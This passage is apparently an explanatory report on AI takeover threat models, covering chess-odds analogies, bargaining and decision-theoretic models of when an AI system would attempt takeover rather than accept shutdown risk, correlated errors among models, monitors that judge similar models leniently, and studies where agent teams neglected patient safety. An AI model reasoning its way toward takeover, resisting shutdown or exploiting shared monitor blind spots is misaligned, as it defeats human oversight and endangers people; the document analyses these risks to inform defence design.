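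AI systems that couldn't communicate might still seek power at around the same time. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a good opportunity at once. One system's attempt could also prompt others to act if they expected to share in its success, or feared that its failure would lead people to restrict them too.

The last two kinds differ in timing. If one AI system escapes human control and another escapes a few days later, people have to deal with both at once. If six months pass, they may have contained the first before the second escapes. Carlsmith therefore considers a long-term correlation easier to avoid, although it also gives more AI systems time to act.

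Much of the disagreement is about which of these to expect. The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book involves a unilateral advantage. Sceptics who point to how widely power is spread mostly deny that AI systems will gain either a unilateral or a coordination advantage. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes something closest to the long-term kind, but its AI systems don't have to seek power. Barak accepts that if AI systems throughout the economy all turned malicious at once, they could cause almost unlimited damage. So he and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether such an advantage will ever exist than about whether people will have learned enough by then.

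### The lesson from chess

Chess shows how a contest with many steps can favour the stronger side. Suppose the better player gains a tenth of a pawn per move on average, but luck typically adds or subtracts four tenths. After one move, that player is ahead 60% of the time. After 40 moves, the average lead is 4 pawns and the typical effect of luck is 2.5, so the better player is ahead 94% of the time. If the better player had started without a knight, which is worth about three pawns, they would be ahead 65% of the time after 40 moves and 92% after 80.

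Games at odds, in which one side starts without some of its pieces, test how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has versions built for such games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes three odds matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. The first three rows of the table show the results, along with those of other odds matches.

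| What the engine gave up | Time limit | Opponent | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Bullet (even faster) | Nakamura | Drew |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 20–14 |
| Rook | Classical (90 minutes or more) | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
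| Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin | Trailed 4–3 with one game left |

Xiong won a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The engine started without its queen and its opponents without one knight. Several other grandmasters tried at various time limits, but only Xiong came out ahead. He had a losing record on his first day and said that practice in even faster queen-odds games had helped him. The score of Benjamin's match comes from a message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). With one game left, Benjamin could at worst draw the match.

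Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes how the engine won at classical time limits. It kept positions complicated and gradually reduced its disadvantage until a serious error by its opponent made the game close. Further small errors then usually decided the game. Nobody beat the engine with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. In this respect, the games fit the idea that many small edges add up.

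Extra time helped the humans a lot. At rook odds, the engine performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games, where its opponents had much longer to think while it still played at blitz speed. A difference of nearly 600 points gives the higher-rated player odds of about 30 to 1. According to Leela Chess Zero, a player rated about 2400 would have an even chance in classical games at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

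Weak players can also beat an engine if they start with enough extra material. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* reports games between an amateur rated about 1100 and Stockfish, another superhuman engine. The amateur won 2% of games when Stockfish started without a rook, about half when it lacked two bishops, and 90% when it lacked its queen. By the usual values of the pieces, these handicaps gave the amateur 14%, 18% and 30% more material than the engine. A single ratio-form contest would need an exponent of about 46 to go from 2% to 90% over that range. This is a rough figure from one player's games, but it suggests that the odds in chess can depend very steeply on material even when the gap in skill is enormous.

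### What corresponds to a move

The analogy with chess works best where an AI system can act often, see the results quickly and adjust, as in hacking or persuading people one conversation at a time. It works poorly for building a weapons factory, because construction and testing may take months however well the AI system plans. The system would make far fewer moves in that time, so accidents or shortages could outweigh its skill.

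Chess players also see the whole board and know all the rules. In a real conflict, each side would have to guess what the other had, and hidden facts could affect every battle. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a commenter suggests that superhuman search is much more valuable when there are more options. An engine with few pieces left has little to search. The world offers far more options than any chessboard, which may favour AI systems, though many of those options take time or money to try.

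The usual advice to a chess player who is ahead in material is to trade pieces, because a simpler position gives the opponent fewer chances. Humanity's equivalent might be to disconnect important systems from networks or shut down data centres. This would work only while people still had an advantage in resources and could act without the help of the AI systems they were resisting.

A draw could be enough for humanity if survival is the goal, and the human won or drew 13 of the 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem. But humanity might not survive its first loss to AI systems strong enough to take over, whereas Xiong could lose on his first day and come back.

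### Formal models of conflict with AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model, a standard theory of why countries fight. The model treats war as a lottery that one side wins with probability p and that destroys a fraction d of the disputed resources. If the AI systems have a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, they and humanity can each expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Both could do better by agreeing to split the resources evenly.

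Goldstein's model contains no separate battles. He treats power as the chance of victory, p, and doesn't specify how p depends on each side's resources. He also leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than humanity, because they would have little reason to bargain. But how sharply p rises with a side's resources could determine whether a bargain is possible.

Suppose war again destroys 20% of the resources, but humans believe the AI systems have 90% as much power as humans do, while the AI systems believe they have 110% as much. Under the lottery form, each side expects about 42% of the resources from war, so there is room for a deal. With an effective exponent of 20, humans expect 71% and the AI systems expect 70%, so no division can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks disagreements about p are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there would be no earlier wars between humans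 and AI to learn from.

Bargains are also harder to keep when small changes in relative power greatly change the odds of victory. If the AI systems' power rose from 90% to 110% of humanity's and the exponent was 20, humans could expect 71% of the resources by fighting early but at most 30% from a deal later. Goldstein cites work suggesting that rational rivals can bargain through gradual shifts in the chance of victory, and that sudden shifts are more dangerous. When the odds are this sensitive to power, even gradual growth in AI capabilities could shift them suddenly.

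*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses a logistic model of a different contest, in which two countries each choose to race to build superintelligence or pause. When the countries are otherwise equal, a country that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time if technological uncertainty is 0.1 and 68% if it is 0.2. The race has a single round, though the paper suggests a sequence of moves as a more realistic extension. If the winner raced, its chance of losing control of its AI is fixed at 15%, however powerful that AI is.

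Models of rivalry between AI systems can also compare times instead of strengths. The first system's attack succeeds if it is ready before the second system has been developed and has prepared its defence. Suppose the attack takes ten days to prepare and the defence takes five. If the second system is three days behind, its defence is ready two days before the attack. If it is 30 days behind, the attack succeeds. For any given set of times, this is an all-or-nothing contest with one battle, so the only uncertainty is how long each step will take.

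*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) removes even that uncertainty by assuming that any takeover attempt succeeds. In its model, the AI system earns a steady reward for as long as it runs, values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's, and has a fixed chance of being shut down in each period. If that chance is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever the AI system loses by making the attempt. An AI system that cares only about its reward will therefore take over unless it would lose more than about 49 periods of reward by trying.

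The conclusion changes if attempts can fail. Suppose failure leads to shutdown and an attempt has no other downside. If the AI system faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period while cooperating, it should try only if its chance of success is above 51%. If the chance of shutdown is 10% per period, cooperation is worth much less, and a 9% chance of success is enough.

The power an AI system needs for a 9% chance of winning depends on the number of battles. If the takeover is a single lottery battle, an AI system with a tenth of humanity's power already has that chance. Its first attempt would probably fail and warn people of the danger. If the takeover is a majority of 101 independent lottery battles, the AI system would have to wait until it had about 77% of humanity's power to get the same chance, so people might see no attempts until AI systems were nearly strong enough to win. An AI system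 that expected to become more powerful might wait even longer, while one that expected people to replace it soon might try earlier.

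## How alike AI systems are, and why it matters for the odds

The odds in that last example are so lopsided only because its 101 battles are independent. Copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy may fool all of them. An event that turned one copy against people might turn the others too. Models from rival companies may not be much more independent, because they learn from much of the same text. Defences that rely on these models may not be much more independent either.

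### Fifteen fronts

Suppose two sides fight on 15 equally important fronts, and the side that wins most of them wins the war. Each front is a lottery battle in which one side has twice the other's power. The table uses the beta-binomial model of shared luck, with correlations that are assumed rather than estimated for any real conflict.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of fronts | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins | Effective exponent |
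|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 15 | 91% | 9% | 3.1 |
| Modest (0.1) | 6.3 | 80% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Strong (0.5) | 1.9 | 69% | 31% | 1.1 |

With the strong correlation, the weaker side's chance of winning is nearly 33%, which is what it would have in a single battle. AI systems with half of humanity's power would therefore gain if the same model guarded every front. If they had twice humanity's power, humanity would be the weaker side, and it would gain if all the attackers had the same flaw.

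Shared luck can also help a strong defender who has to hold every front. If the defender has a 0.95 probability of holding each of the 15 fronts, it holds them all 46% of the time when the outcomes are independent and 85% of the time when their correlation is 0.5, because its defeats are then concentrated in fewer wars.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and checked how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, which covered 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different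 designs.

This measure leaves out how often both models fail at once, which is what matters for battles. A battle has only two results, so any two defeats count as "the same wrong answer", even if they have different causes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models agree, correcting for their accuracy. The measure is zero when they agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. It also accounts for how confident each model is and which wrong answer it prefers. If there are only two possible answers, the models are equally accurate and we ignore confidence, it equals the correlation ρ. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, again across different developers.

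In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) calculated ρ directly by marking each answer right or wrong. Among 15 models from nine developers, the average ρ was 0.46 on a mixture of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, and 0.38 on a harder set. At 0.46, 15 models are equivalent to only about two independent ones.

Even this correlation between the models' answers equals the correlation between fronts only in a special case, where a different model guards each front and the attacker tries the same randomly chosen trick on all of them. The tricks then correspond to the questions. If the attacker needs a different, unrelated trick for each front, the results could be nearly independent even with the same model on every front.

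Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed together on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Whether models share random errors or fixed flaws also matters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from the same model varied independently around its average answer to each question. But the models' average errors were strongly correlated, at 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases. This means the models mostly erred in the same direction on the same questions, even when asked repeatedly.

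A fixed flaw adds luck to a war only if the enemy's finding it depends on chance. If the enemy is certain to find it, the flaw can still mislead forecasters, but it doesn't make the war's outcome any more random.

Models' writing is similar too, though this is weaker evidence, partly because two models can write alike and still fail at different tasks. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and found that answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82% on a numerical measure of meaning. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request score highly even when their ideas differ. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's main threshold for similarity. The original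 pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the effect. Neither study compared the models with people.

### How agents behave in groups

Identical agents may behave alike even when they would do better to differ. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

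When copies of a model all make the same choice, they can waste effort. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 still had jobs to finish and had to choose between a server that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. When they learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure, all nine chose it in each of 24 trials, so they finished six jobs instead of eight. In a Colonel Blotto game, copies that couldn't communicate might all attack the same front.

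The problem has a simple remedy, at least for some models. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, agents running on two other models spread out more and finished more jobs. So it would be unwise to count on AI attackers getting in each other's way.

Groups can also be less careful than their members. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it couldn't do both. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

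With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So how a model behaves alone, or in one kind of team, is a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

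Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from agents leaving safety to someone else. They were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained less in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. A defence made of many AI agents could have the same weakness on every front if people organised all the agents the same way.

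*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that work for different people with a single agent serving everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios. When researchers had to share a limited computing budget, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

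Many AI systems don't automatically work together effectively, but a small change to their instructions can quickly make them do so. In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded with 70.5% of urgent patients at first, and with 95.3% after the researchers told them to book patients promptly and act on information from other callers. The single agent succeeded with 84.3%.

Neither study measured how closely the results of separate battles are correlated, but both suggest that a change in circumstances can affect many copies in the same way. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents with no lasting hostile goal might still turn against people together, because bad ideas spread among them or something in a shared environment triggers them all. This resembles the short-term correlation that Carlsmith describes.

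### Shared suppliers

Defences can fail together even if they use different AI models, because they may depend on the same cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud computing market, according to figures from the consultancy Synergy in Al-Eqtisadiah's *الأعطال التقنية تكشف هشاشة اعتماد العالم على شركات الحوسبة السحابية* (2026). They also account for 63% of worldwide investment in cloud infrastructure.

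In November 2026, a Microsoft outage hit police departments, schools and governments, along with OpenAI and Anthropic (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Al-Eqtisadiah attributes the outage to a faulty update that overloaded Microsoft's servers, and reports that it lasted 18 hours. It disrupted all these organisations without anyone having to attack each one separately. Haranas found that software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, rather than cyberattacks, caused most of the year's big outages.

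An outage like this could also stop AI systems trying to take over, if they ran on the same servers. It would help them only if they had computers elsewhere or recovered faster than their opponents.

Software itself may be becoming more alike. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that one tool, Claude Code, would write over 20% of the public changes to code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, by the end of 2026. If Claude Code tended to repeat a security mistake, that mistake could appear in thousands of programs. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that although AI assistants were making programmers' style and default settings more uniform, their overall approaches to problems stayed diverse. A shared default can still be enough for an attacker if it is insecure.

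### How separate could defences be?

Chen's results suggest that the obvious precaution of using models from several developers helps only a little. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a larger difference among 17 models that answer questions about images, but even models from different families had highly correlated results.

| Models and questions | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
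|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family weren't clearly more alike than any others.

Letting several models vote may therefore add less protection than it seems to. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. This was partly because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weaker models probably lowered the majority's score as well. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always pick it.

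Anderson recommends using a different model to monitor an AI system, ideally one from another family. Even these monitors may be too lenient towards models that reason similarly. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

Developers could try to train models to fail differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but notes that ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. Two mediocre monitors that miss different attacks could together stop more than two excellent ones that miss the same attacks. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, whereas 5% get past a pair that both miss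 the same 5%.

People may provide more variety than AI models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other questions and the measure creates some correlation. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would always be identical.

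Human judgement is also not fully independent of AI judgement. Spiro found that the models' errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as human errors had before ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because the models learned from human writing, though the comparison covered only five subjects. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had since influenced skilled human forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect. Less experienced people might rely on AI more.

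Defences that don't use AI, such as physical locks, paper records and manual controls, avoid the models' shared mistakes, but they can still depend on common suppliers. The November outage, for example, reached police departments even though human officers can make their own decisions. Organisations could look for such links by switching off one supplier at a time during an exercise and checking which supposedly separate defences fail at the same time.
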